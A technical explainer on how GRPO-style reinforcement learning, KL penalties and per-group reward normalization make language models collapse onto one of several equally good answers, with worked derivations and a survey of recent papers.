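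The form of the KL penalty matters more. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the responses that the new policy gives. Reversing the order, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the responses that the reference policy gives, so abandoning a common one is very costly. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.001, the weaver gets 98% of the probability in the example, the thief 1%, the river 0.8% and the glacier 0.2%. The weaver still dominates, but another metaphor would appear about once in 50 responses. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO and some other methods may have estimated the reversed penalty by accident. The exponential formula could therefore overstate how completely such methods eliminate the alternatives.

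### Stopping before the optimum

All these calculations describe the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training a toy policy to choose among 100 tokens for 3,000 steps. At low β, the policy collapsed onto the highest-reward token. At high β, it covered more of the good tokens but also gave more probability to poor ones. A language model has vastly more possible responses, and developers usually stop training it before it reaches the best policy.

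An idealized model of training shows what stopping early does. Suppose each small step raises the log-probability of a response in proportion to how far its reward, after the KL penalty, exceeds the average. Let t be the step size times the number of steps. The log-odds of two answers have then moved by

(δ/β) · (1 − e^(−βt))

Early in training, this is about δ · t, which doesn't depend on β because the penalty is still too small to matter. Stopping at time t gives the same policy as training to the optimum with a larger coefficient, β / (1 − e^(−βt)). With β = 0.001 and t = 100, the equivalent coefficient is about 0.0105, and the weaver's share is 90% instead of almost 100%. A gap of several β may therefore have little effect in a short run if δ · t is well below 1.

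In practice, a trained model's answers can also be less varied than the best policy's. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this happens when β is small and the network cannot represent the best policy exactly. Learning to give one fixed answer is easier than matching a whole distribution of answers, because the model only has to make each token of the fixed answer highly probable.

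The objective is only slightly lower for a policy that always gives the same metaphor than for the best policy. In the example at β = 0.01, the best policy has an objective value of 2.0348, and a policy that always answers with the weaver has 2.0339. The reference policy has 2.0170, so always answering with the weaver achieves about 95% of the possible improvement over it.

Xu notes that each update uses only a small batch of randomly sampled responses, and that the resulting noise can keep a policy from settling when several answers are nearly tied. Two runs with the same reward model could therefore favor different metaphors, particularly if they stop while the effect of the score gap is still small compared with the noise.

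## What training does when rewards are exactly equal

If two answers receive exactly the same reward, the best policy gives them the same relative probabilities as the reference policy does, whatever the value of β. A model that starts out choosing the river over the weaver 60 to 40 should still do so after training. GX-Chen and colleagues found this in a small simulation, where one answer was 15 times as probable as another with the same reward, both before and after training. But when they trained a language model, it nearly always settled on one of two equally rewarded answers.

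### Training a model to print 1 or 2

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. During training, it earned a reward of 1.0 for printing either number in the right format and 0 for anything else, whether or not its choices were random. The researchers repeated the training with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03 and with different random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favored.

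The formula for the best policy can't explain all of these results. The base model gave 1 more often than 2, so the best policy would too, at every β. A strong initial preference could account for the runs that ended on 1, but not for the minority that ended on 2.

The model was also able to give both numbers. In other runs, the researchers gave the less likely number a bonus of β times the difference between the two reference log-probabilities, which makes the two equally probable under the best policy. Many of these runs produced 1s and 2s nearly equally often.

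### Why the likelier answer gains

The simplest model of training gives each answer i its own adjustable number, or logit, z_i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^z over all answers. Training then raises the average reward J by following its gradient, in four steps:

1. The average reward is J = Σ p_k · r_k.
2. Raising z_i makes answer i more probable and all the others less probable in proportion, so the slope of J with respect to z_i is p_i(r_i − J).
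3. The log-odds of answers i and j equal z_i − z_j, so they change at the rate p_i(r_i − J) − p_j(r_j − J).
4. If both answers have the same reward r, this rate is (p_i − p_j)(r − J).

The likelier answer therefore increases its lead over the other as long as the average reward J is below r. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, r − J is the share of wrong answers. Both correct answers get the same reward, but the policy produces the likelier one more often, so training reinforces it more.

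Suppose a policy starts with 30% on one correct answer, 20% on another and 50% on a wrong one. The table follows it without a KL penalty. (The difference e^(−z_2) − e^(−z_1) stays constant throughout, which makes an exact calculation possible.)

| Wrong answers remaining | Odds of the likelier correct answer to the other | Its share of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 69% |
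| 1% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 12.8 | 93% |

Each tenfold cut in wrong answers takes about ten times as long as the one before, so the drift slows but never stops. A policy that makes fewer mistakes at the start drifts less. If only 10% of answers were wrong at the start, with the same 60 to 40 split, the likelier answer would make up 70% of correct answers, rather than 83%, by the time 1% of answers were wrong.

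A KL penalty weakly pulls the odds back toward the reference policy. Once no wrong answers remain, the log-odds return at a rate of 2β · p_i · p_j times their distance from the reference log-odds. If β is 0.001 and the split has moved from 60:40 to 99:1, that rate is about 0.00008, while the drift in the table began at 0.05, roughly 600 times as fast. The best policy still has the reference odds, but a training run may end long before the model returns to them.

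#### An update that preserves ties

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an update rule without this drift. The rule multiplies each answer's probability by e^(ηA), where η is the step size and A is the answer's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The log-odds between two answers change by η times the difference in their advantages, which is zero when their rewards are equal, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If the rewards differ even slightly, the answer with the higher reward eventually becomes far more likely than the other, unless something counteracts the update.

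Unlike the plain gradient, Chen and colleagues' rule corrects for how often each answer is sampled. It divides a sampled answer's advantage by its probability, so a rare answer gets fewer but larger pushes, and the average push is the same for both answers.

The abstract of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* says the log-odds change in proportion to the reward difference, which fits the tie-preserving rule. But the paper's theorem assumes softmax logits and the plain gradient, which give the formula in step 3 above. The paper's conclusion that the probabilities of equally rewarded answers also drift apart depends on those assumptions. A real language model follows neither rule exactly, because its answers share network weights, so a change that favors one answer also affects others.

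Two of the paper's experiments suggest that frequency matters in practice. In the first, a program moved through a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, A and B. There were 35 paths to A and only 7 to B, so the program would reach A 83% of the time if all paths were equally likely. When trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus, it reached both endpoints early on, but by the end it reached A nearly 100% of the time. An answer that a model can word in many ways has a similar advantage over one it can word in only a few.

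The other experiment used puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding a cause-and-effect diagram that fits some observations. Every valid solution earned a reward of 1. After Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with GRPO and a KL penalty, its samples included 16% of the valid solutions on the causal puzzles, 32% on a 3D reconstruction task and 9.5% on a logic task. Dividing each solution's reward by its frequency in the sampled group raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. This change removes the extra credit for being common, so the improvement fits the explanation. But it also rewards rare solutions more, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would keep the original proportions if the frequency effect alone were removed.

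### The effect of chance in sampling

When two answers start out equally likely, p_i − p_j is zero, so the drift formula gives no drift toward either. But training uses samples, which rarely contain equal numbers of both answers. Suppose a policy answers 1 and 2 with probability 40% each and gives a badly formatted answer 20% of the time. In a group of eight responses, the number of 1s minus the number of 2s has a standard deviation of about 2.5. One of the two will usually receive more reinforcement, so the next group starts from slightly uneven odds.

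From then on, the drift tends to favor whichever number is already more likely. Early luck can also reverse a mild initial preference, which would explain how some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs ended on 2.

An answer that becomes rare has trouble recovering. If its probability is 1%, it is absent from 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64. Whenever such a group contains both wrong answers and the common correct answer, the update raises the common answer's probability without reinforcing the rare one.

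GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a correctly formatted "1" scores higher than a badly formatted response, training reinforces the digit as well as the format, even though the reward doesn't favor 1 over 2.

### When a whole group gets the same reward

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if all the responses in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL penalty. (Implementations have to avoid dividing by a standard deviation of zero, usually by adding a small constant.)

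Groups in which every response is correct become common as a model improves. If 90% of a model's responses are correct, all eight responses in a group are correct 43% of the time. At 99%, this happens 92% of the time. Because the scores in these groups are exactly tied, the proportions of the different correct answers almost stop drifting.

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only on math problems that the base model had solved in all eight attempts. GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 35.8 to 38.7 for Qwen3-4B. These small gains arose partly because a model that solves a problem eight times out of eight can fail on a later attempt.

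The researchers tried several ways to make these problems more useful for training. One was to add a reward model's score to the reward for correctness, so that correct solutions could get different advantages. The benchmark averages rose to 29.6 and 40.2. The added scores may have carried useful information, but they also reintroduced a tie-break between correct solutions. The benchmarks measured accuracy, so we can't tell whether the models came to use fewer kinds of solution.

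Another method, zero-padding, adds a few imaginary failures with zero reward to each group. With eight correct responses and two imaginary zeros, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so every correct response gets the same advantage of 0.5. By the drift formula, this should still favor the common correct responses indefinitely, because the padded average reward is always below 1. Adding two zeros raised the smaller model's average accuracy to 29.2, slightly above that of ordinary GRPO, but lowered the larger model's to 32.9, below where it had started.

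A learned reward model almost never gives every answer in a group the same score, so even eight good metaphors for time get some positive and some negative advantages. Training with such a model therefore still has a signal when every answer is good, unlike training with rewards that tie exactly once every answer is correct.

### Training on random rewards

Rewards can also be equal on average even when they differ within a group. If a coin toss decides whether each response gets 1 or 0, every possible response has an expected reward of one half. The drift formula then gives zero, because r and J are the same.

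Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they trained it with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

The change in the model's habits matters more for the choice among equally rewarded answers. Qwen2.5-Math models often write out a program while solving a problem, although they can't run it. Shao and colleagues found that the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, which include random rewards, rewards that carry little information about correctness, and rewards that favor wrong answers.

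They attribute this to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before the rule stops reinforcing it. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so the rule never limits its increase. Clipping therefore reduces how much lucky rewards reinforce rare tokens, but does not do the same for common ones.

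The rule also has a lower limit, which stops a token's probability from falling too far. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the upper limit reduces variety and the lower limit increases it. The net effect depends on how often training reaches each limit.

Later papers disagree about where the gains in accuracy came from:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames leaked test problems. If the model has already memorized the answers, they have a high probability, and the clipping bias makes them more probable still. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
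- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account and traces the shortcut to particular layers of the network.
- Chen and colleagues prove that the clipping bias is too small to act as a useful learning signal. They also find gains in Llama and QwQ models, which leaked Qwen-Math data can't explain. In their account clipping makes the model more confident, which does not by itself make it more accurate.
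- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the prompts matter. Qwen2.5-Math improved when the random rewards were for math problems. With prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one math benchmark and got worse on another.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. According to the paper, the studies agree that a strong initial tendency in the model can outweigh the effect we would expect from the rewards, and that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

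Random rewards can reduce variety even without clipping. If a policy chooses between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, and is trained with plain gradient updates on coin-toss rewards, the log-odds follow a random walk in which the variance of each step is proportional to p(1 − p). The steps are largest when the answers are equally likely and tiny when one is nearly certain, so the policy can move away from an even split quickly but takes a long time to return once it strongly favors one answer.

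### How tie-breaks change variety

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over responses. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, relate its change in one update to the advantages:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π(y|x), A(x, y) )

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if likely responses tend to have higher advantages. The formula follows quickly from the rule that multiplies probabilities by e^(ηA):

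1. For a small step, each probability p changes by about η · p · (A − average A).
2. Entropy is −Σ p · log p, and since the changes in p add up to zero, it changes by −Σ (change in p) · log p.
3. Putting the first expression into the second gives −η times the covariance.

So the effect of a tie-break depends on which answer it favors. In the earlier example of four metaphors for time, the river starts at 40% and the glacier at 10%. If the reward model gives the river a small bonus, the covariance is positive and variety falls. If it gives the glacier the same bonus instead, the covariance is negative and variety rises at first.

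A bias toward typical text pushes entropy down. If equally good answers differ in score only by α · log π_ref, then at the start of training the covariance between an answer's score and its log-probability is α times the variance of the log-probabilities, which is positive unless all the answers are equally likely. *No Free Lunch* (2025) makes the same argument about training that rewards a model for its own confidence. That reward is the average log-probability per token, so the covariance is strongly positive and every update lowers entropy.

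For the plain gradient, the advantage in the formula must be multiplied by the response's probability. Likelier correct answers then get a larger value, so variety can fall even when all the correct answers have the same advantage.

In practice, the covariance is at best a rough guide to the change in entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured both throughout several training runs and found that they were generally weakly correlated. The paper suggests that this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in practice. Chen and colleagues found that entropy also changed when rewards were random, although the covariance is then zero on average and entropy should stay the same. The formula leaves out clipping and the smaller, second-order effects of each update.

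### Many optimal policies, but often one answer

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that when rewards are 1 or 0 and there is no KL penalty, every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal. With a KL penalty, as its weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches just one of these, the reference policy with the wrong answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions.

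*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that without an entropy bonus, any optimal policy gives a single response with certainty. That can't be right when several responses are correct, because a policy that picks between two of them at random also earns a reward of 1 every time. The proof shows only that some optimal policy gives a single response. The paper also reports that GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on a set of competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Each of these problems has only one correct final answer, so the result doesn't show how the model would choose among several.

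*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that collapse gets worse when a model can't represent the ideal mixture, and tests this on a model small enough for everything to be calculated exactly. The model writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model is limited because it chooses the third digit based only on the second, without access to the first.

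Such a model can be right every time by copying each digit from the one before. At β = 0.2, the trained model gave 000, 111 or 222 97% of the time. It gave 000 alone 97% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.01. At small β, an unrestricted best policy would have put about 49% of its probability on the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

The limitation explains why the model lost most of those six sequences, but not why it also dropped 111 and 222. A model that copies digits can produce all three repeated sequences without ever being wrong. Mixing them in their reference proportions incurs a smaller KL penalty than always answering 000, so it scores higher on the objective at every β above zero. The model could therefore have represented a better policy than the one gradient ascent reached.

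A model without this limitation, which could look at both earlier digits and therefore represent the ideal mixture, still collapsed when training started from the base model with a small β. The paper's explanation is that the strong early pressure to stop giving wrong answers moves the policy toward a single correct answer before it can get near the mixture. The drift toward the likelier answer is also fastest during this early period. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

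## How per-prompt normalization enlarges near-ties

If eight metaphors for time get exactly the same score, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the scores don't move the policy. If one scores 0.01 higher than the rest, GRPO pushes the policy toward that metaphor as hard as if it were the only acceptable answer, because the last step of the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

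### Identical advantages from different gaps

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* with two groups of three responses, each given a reward from 0 to 1. One group contains a failure, a half success and a full success, and the other contains three responses of almost the same quality.

| Step | Wide group | Narrow group |
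|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 |
| Minus the mean | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.408 | 0.0408 |
| Advantages | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

The same thing happens with any group. Multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by that number, so the number cancels when one is divided by the other.

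A group of eight in which seven responses tie and one scores higher by δ shows this with no numbers for the scores at all:

1. The mean is δ/8 above the seven tied scores.
2. The best response is 7δ/8 above the mean, and the others are δ/8 below it.
3. The squared deviations add up to 7δ²/8. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of δ/√8.
4. The advantages are 7/√8 = 2.47 for the best response and −1/√8 = −0.35 for each of the others.

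These advantages do not depend on the gap δ. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones gets exactly the same advantages. Step 3 uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. Some implementations use the population standard deviation, which divides by G and gives advantages of 2.65 and −0.38 instead.

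A tiny penalty can have as large an effect as a tiny bonus. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training models to examine very large images, considers a group of twelve correct responses, one of which receives a small penalty for zooming in one more time than necessary. However small the penalty, that response gets an advantage of −3.32. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1.

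*Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a similar example with groups of 16. A single success gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it beats the failures by a full point or by 0.1 points of partial credit.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a reward gap on one prompt counts relative to the same gap on another prompt, and relative to the KL penalty. It preserves the ratios between gaps within a group. In the earlier table of four responses to the time prompt, the river response scored 0.4 points higher than the pickpocket response and 3.4 points higher than the response that wasn't a metaphor. The second gap is 8.5 times the first both before and after the division.

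### The 1/σ factor and the "illusory advantage"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trace the effect through the gradient. Leave out clipping and the KL penalty, and write Δr_i for a response's score minus the group mean and σ for the group's standard deviation. Every response in the group has the same σ, so it can move outside the sum:

gradient = (1/σ) · (1/G) · Σ Δr_i · ∇ log π(y_i|x)

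The rest of the expression is the gradient without the division by σ. If σ is 0.01, the division makes the update a hundred times as large.

A near-tied group gets about as strong an update as a group with clear differences in quality, because the average squared advantage is 1 in every group whose scores are not all equal, as *ViRA* proves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient's size is proportional to 1/σ, but that holds only if the deviations Δr_i stay fixed, and in a near-tied group they are small too.

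For groups with only two different scores, we can calculate the size of the update exactly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of G answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, GRPO's update is

(√(k(G − k)) / G) · (average gradient of correct answers − average gradient of wrong answers)

where each answer's gradient is the direction that makes it more probable. By scale invariance, the same formula holds if the two scores are 1.81 and 1.80. Without the division, the multiplier would be δ · k(G − k)/G². For four river metaphors at 1.81 and four weaver metaphors at 1.80, that is 0.0025, compared with 0.5 after the division.

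Normalization also enlarges errors in the scores. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate another, proves that an error of fixed size distorts the advantages more as the spread of the group's scores shrinks. An error of 0.02 in one score shifts that response's advantage by about 0.02 if the standard deviation is 1, but by about 0.4 if it is 0.05.

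Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage". They found that reward models for images often give very similar scores to similar-looking images made from the same prompt. During training with GRPO, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colors and another to an unnaturally dark style.

This evidence all comes from image generation, where eight images from one prompt may resemble each other more than eight metaphors do. It also doesn't show how much of the damage came from the division. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking the advantages would only slow the drift, because the policy would still be optimizing scores that don't track quality. Their remedy replaces scores with win rates, which changes the reward as well as the spread.

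### The final policy when two answers differ by a fixed gap

Equal updates on every prompt might be harmless if the KL penalty eventually stopped them in the same place. To check this, suppose the policy can give only two answers, a and b, which are equally likely under the reference policy, and a always scores δ higher. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) work out where training settles in cases like this in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*

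1. With the usual KL penalty, the final policy has the form we derived earlier, with each answer's average advantage in place of its reward. The log-odds of a and b are therefore D/β, where D is the average advantage of a minus that of b, in groups drawn from the final policy itself.
2. Suppose we subtract the group mean and don't divide. Replacing one b in the group with an a raises that response's score by δ and the group mean by δ/G, so D = δ(1 − 1/G). With RLOO, which leaves the response out of its own baseline, D is exactly δ and the log-odds are δ/β.
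3. Now divide by the population standard deviation. If k of the G responses are a, the standard deviation is δ√(k(G − k))/G. The advantage of a is √((G − k)/k) and that of b is −√(k/(G − k)), so δ cancels.
4. When β is small, a takes over almost completely. Nearly all groups then contain only a, which gives an advantage of 0. If a b does appear, it is alone among G − 1 copies of a, and its advantage is −√(G − 1). D is therefore close to √(G − 1).
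5. The log-odds settle near √(G − 1)/β, whatever δ is.

With δ = 0.01, β = 0.04 and G = 8, the log-odds without the division are 0.25, a split of 56% to 44%. (Subtracting the full group mean instead of RLOO's baseline makes it 55% to 45%.) With the division, the log-odds are 2.65/0.04, or about 66, so a is about 5 × 10^28 times as likely as b.

We should check step 4's assumption that a takes over. D is smallest when the two answers are equally common, where it equals 1.86 for G = 8. The log-odds must therefore be at least 1.86/0.04, or about 46. This gives b a probability of at most about 10^−20, so the assumption holds and training cannot settle anywhere else.

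Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose a over b 50.25% of the time. To reach the same odds without the division, a would need a lead of 2.65 points, at which people would choose it 93% of the time.

#### With GRPO's own penalty

The odds are less extreme with the penalty that GRPO normally uses. Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient matches that of the reversed KL divergence discussed earlier. If p is the probability of a, training with equal reference probabilities then settles where

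(1 − p) · (1 + pD/β) = ½

For the same example, this gives 99.2% for a and 0.8% for b. Without the division, the split is again about 55% to 45%. The table shows how the result depends on group size, with β = 0.04 and any gap above zero.

| Group size | Log-odds with the usual KL penalty | Share of the higher-scoring answer with GRPO's own penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 98.0% |
| 8 | 66 | 99.2% |
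| 64 | 198 | 99.7% |

In a group of two, normalization gives the higher-scoring response 1 and the lower-scoring one −1, however small the gap between their scores. In a larger group the result can be more extreme, because a single b among 63 copies of a gets a normalized score further from zero than it would when paired with one a.

#### What the calculation assumes

This calculation covers one prompt in isolation. In a real model, updates on other prompts change the same weights and could push the policy either way. It also ignores clipping and uses the average update, which leaves out random variation between samples.

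It also ignores the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation. Li and colleagues use 0.0001. If one response in a group of eight leads by 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.0035, so the constant lowers the advantages by less than 3%. If the lead is 0.0001, the constant lowers them by almost three quarters. The constant therefore shrinks the advantages that come from rounding differences but barely changes those that come from ordinary near-ties.

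Training would also stop long before the log-odds reached 66, because b would almost never turn up in a sample. In the softmax model from the discussion of equal rewards, the log-odds change at a rate of 2p(1 − p) times the remaining pull, which becomes tiny as p approaches 1. If the step size times the number of steps is 100, a's probability is about 99.8% with the division and 55% without it. Whether the log-odds ever reach 66 matters little in practice, because at 99.8% a chatbot already almost never gives b, even though the two answers are nearly tied.

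### When scores also vary within each class

The two-answer example ignores differences in wording. Real river metaphors are worded in many ways and get different scores, and this variation keeps the group's standard deviation from shrinking to the size of the gap between classes.

Suppose the scores in both the river class and the weaver class have a standard deviation of s, and the average river scores δ higher. If s is much larger than δ, the standard deviation of a large group is close to s, however the group divides between rivers and weavers. The division then turns a gap of δ into an average difference in advantage of about δ/s, and the log-odds settle near

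δ/(βs)

as long as the wordings stay equally varied. The size of the gap matters again. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.04, the split is 92% to 8% if s is 0.1, 56% to 44% if s is 1, and almost even if s is 20.

A formula from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE What Fails*, a paper on visual reasoning, shows how the two cases connect. In a group of eight, suppose one response leads the average of the other seven by δ, and those seven have a standard deviation of s. The leader's advantage is then

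√7 / √(1 + 8s²/δ²)

The advantage is 2.65 if the others tie exactly, 2.55 if s is a tenth of the gap, and 0.88 if s equals the gap. If s is ten times the gap, it is 0.09, close to δ/s. A small lead therefore gets an advantage close to 2.65 only when the other responses differ from each other by much less than that lead.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges a gap if the standard deviation is below 1 and shrinks it if it is above 1. Both happen, because raw scores differ so much between reward models. The table compares two equally correct answers, Novak Djokovic and Barbora Strýcová, in a group that contains each of the eight Wimbledon names once.

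| | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in score | 0.4 | 0.036 |
| Standard deviation of the eight scores | about 8 | 0.019 |
| Gap in advantage | about 0.05 | 1.9 |

Without the division, Skywork V1 would favor Djokovic about eleven times as strongly as ArmoRM does. With it, ArmoRM favors Djokovic roughly forty times as strongly as Skywork V1 does. Turning the division on would therefore weaken the arbitrary preference for Djokovic for a developer who trains with Skywork V1, but make it much stronger for one who uses ArmoRM.

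Whether a gap is a near-tie therefore also depends on the other answers in the group. Skywork V1's gap between Djokovic and Strýcová looks small when the group includes wrong or low-scoring names. If the policy gave only those two answers, the standard deviation would fall to at most 0.2, and the gap in advantage would be at least 2.

### How the effect can feed itself

Training usually removes the worst answers first. In the earlier example of four responses to the time prompt, the policy might learn to replace the one that wasn't a metaphor with a glacier metaphor that scores 1.8, the same as the weaver metaphor.

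| Response | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| River | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Weaver | 0.57 | 0 |
| Pickpocket | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| Fourth response | −1.72 | 0 |

The three original scores haven't changed, but the difference in advantage between the river and the pickpocket has grown almost tenfold, from 0.29 to 2.83. Training now makes the pickpocket less likely instead of more likely. Subtracting the mean would be enough to turn its advantage negative, but without the division the difference in advantage would be 0.4, the same as the difference between the original scores.

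Vojnovic and Yun describe the same process in terms of the KL penalty. Dividing the rewards by σ has the same effect on the final policy as multiplying β by σ. As the policy concentrates on one answer, σ falls, and the penalty for moving away from the reference becomes weaker relative to the rewards. In the limit of large groups, with two answers whose rewards differ by 0.01, σ is 0.005 at an even split and 0.001 at 99 to 1. A nominal β of 0.04 therefore acts like 0.0002 at first and like 0.00004 later.

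Small groups limit this feedback. In a group of eight, a lone b's advantage cannot fall below −2.65, whereas in a very large group with 99 a's for every b, each b's advantage would be about −10.

Training can also reduce the variety of wordings. Suppose river metaphors score 0.05 higher on average than weaver metaphors, β is 0.04, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. The predicted split is 78% to 22%. If training favors a few high-scoring wordings and the standard deviation drops to 0.25, the predicted split becomes 99.3% to 0.7%, although the gap between the classes is the same.

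*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related cycle across tasks. Tasks on which the policy's answers are already similar produce the strongest and most consistent updates. These tasks dominate the batch, which leaves less of the learning signal for tasks with more varied answers, and their own answers become even more similar.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the cycle eventually stops, because groups in which every answer is correct contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would have no spread in reward on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 math problems. A learned reward model would give nearly all such groups a small spread, and GRPO would divide by it. Even after a policy has settled on river metaphors, each new group of them still produces a full-strength update, now based on differences in wording.

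### The case for the division

Normalization is useful because it can let developers use the same KL coefficient and learning rate for reward models whose scores differ by tens of points and for those whose scores differ by hundredths. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) argues that normalization also makes GRPO well suited to learned or noisy reward models, because it reduces the effect of scale and bias in their scores.

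That is right about scale, and about any bias that adds the same amount to every answer. But the division enlarges small differences whether they come from noise or from quality. *Rufus-Air* draws the opposite conclusion for its judge-scored search tasks and drops the division because the reward is noisy.

The division does little harm when a program marks answers right or wrong. Two rewards of 0 and 1 can't be nearly tied, so the standard deviation of a mixed group can't be tiny. Li and colleagues calculate the range for groups of eight:

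- With one correct answer, or one wrong one, the sample standard deviation is 0.354.
- With four correct answers, it is 0.535.
- The largest possible scaling factor is therefore 1.51 times the smallest.

The factor 1/σ varies even less in actual training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) recorded it over five GRPO runs with groups of eight. It averaged 2.84 on the hardest prompts and 2.43 on the easiest, a difference of 17%.

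For groups of G answers, the bound on the ratio is G/(2√(G − 1)), so it gets looser as groups grow. It is about 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4 for groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used. Scores that can take values between 0 and 1 have no such bound.

#### A test with fractional rewards

Li and colleagues studied fractional rewards while training models to recommend films. When several people reply to a Reddit request with different titles, one possible reward for a recommended title is the share of those people who named it. If 40 people replied, a title that one of them named earns 1/40, and a title that all of them named earns 1. If only one list in a group scores at all, it gets the same advantage with either reward, so normalization can make one person's vote count as much as 40.

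They also consider differences no larger than the sampling noise in those shares. The division turns these into advantages of ordinary size, whose signs depend on who happened to reply.

Averaged rewards and per-group division led to a breakdown in one run with Llama 3.2 3B, which had no control on list length. The KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With a length control, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally. With per-group division, it found 22.5% of the titles people had named, compared with 21.9% when the researchers divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They call the fortyfold enlargement a worst case, not a typical outcome.

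This is evidence for the division, but it applies less to metaphors than it may seem to. In Li and colleagues' data, 88% of the titles were each named by only one person. Most groups that scored at all therefore had only two reward values, zero and one person's share, and the division turned them back into misses and hits. Enlarging that difference was useful because a hit is better than a miss. But when a reward model scores two equally good metaphors 0.01 apart, there may be no difference in quality to enlarge.

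### Batch-level scaling and mean-centering

The division gives near-ties extra weight because each prompt has its own divisor. Batch-level scaling still subtracts the mean of each prompt's group, but it divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / std of the batch

Suppose half the groups in a batch have a reward standard deviation of 1, and the other half, whose answers nearly tie, have one of 0.02. Per-group division gives both halves equally large advantages. Batch-level scaling, as *ViRA* notes, preserves the ratio between any two advantages in the batch. Here it divides everything by about 0.71, if we calculate the standard deviation from the centered scores, so advantages in the near-tied groups stay one-fiftieth as large as those in the others.

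The batch's spread can still fall during training. If the answers to all prompts become more alike, the shared divisor shrinks, which enlarges every remaining difference. But a single group that converged would barely change the divisor in Li and colleagues' setup, because they scored 384 lists per step, eight for each of 48 requests.

Mean-centering drops the division altogether:

A_i = r_i − mean of the group

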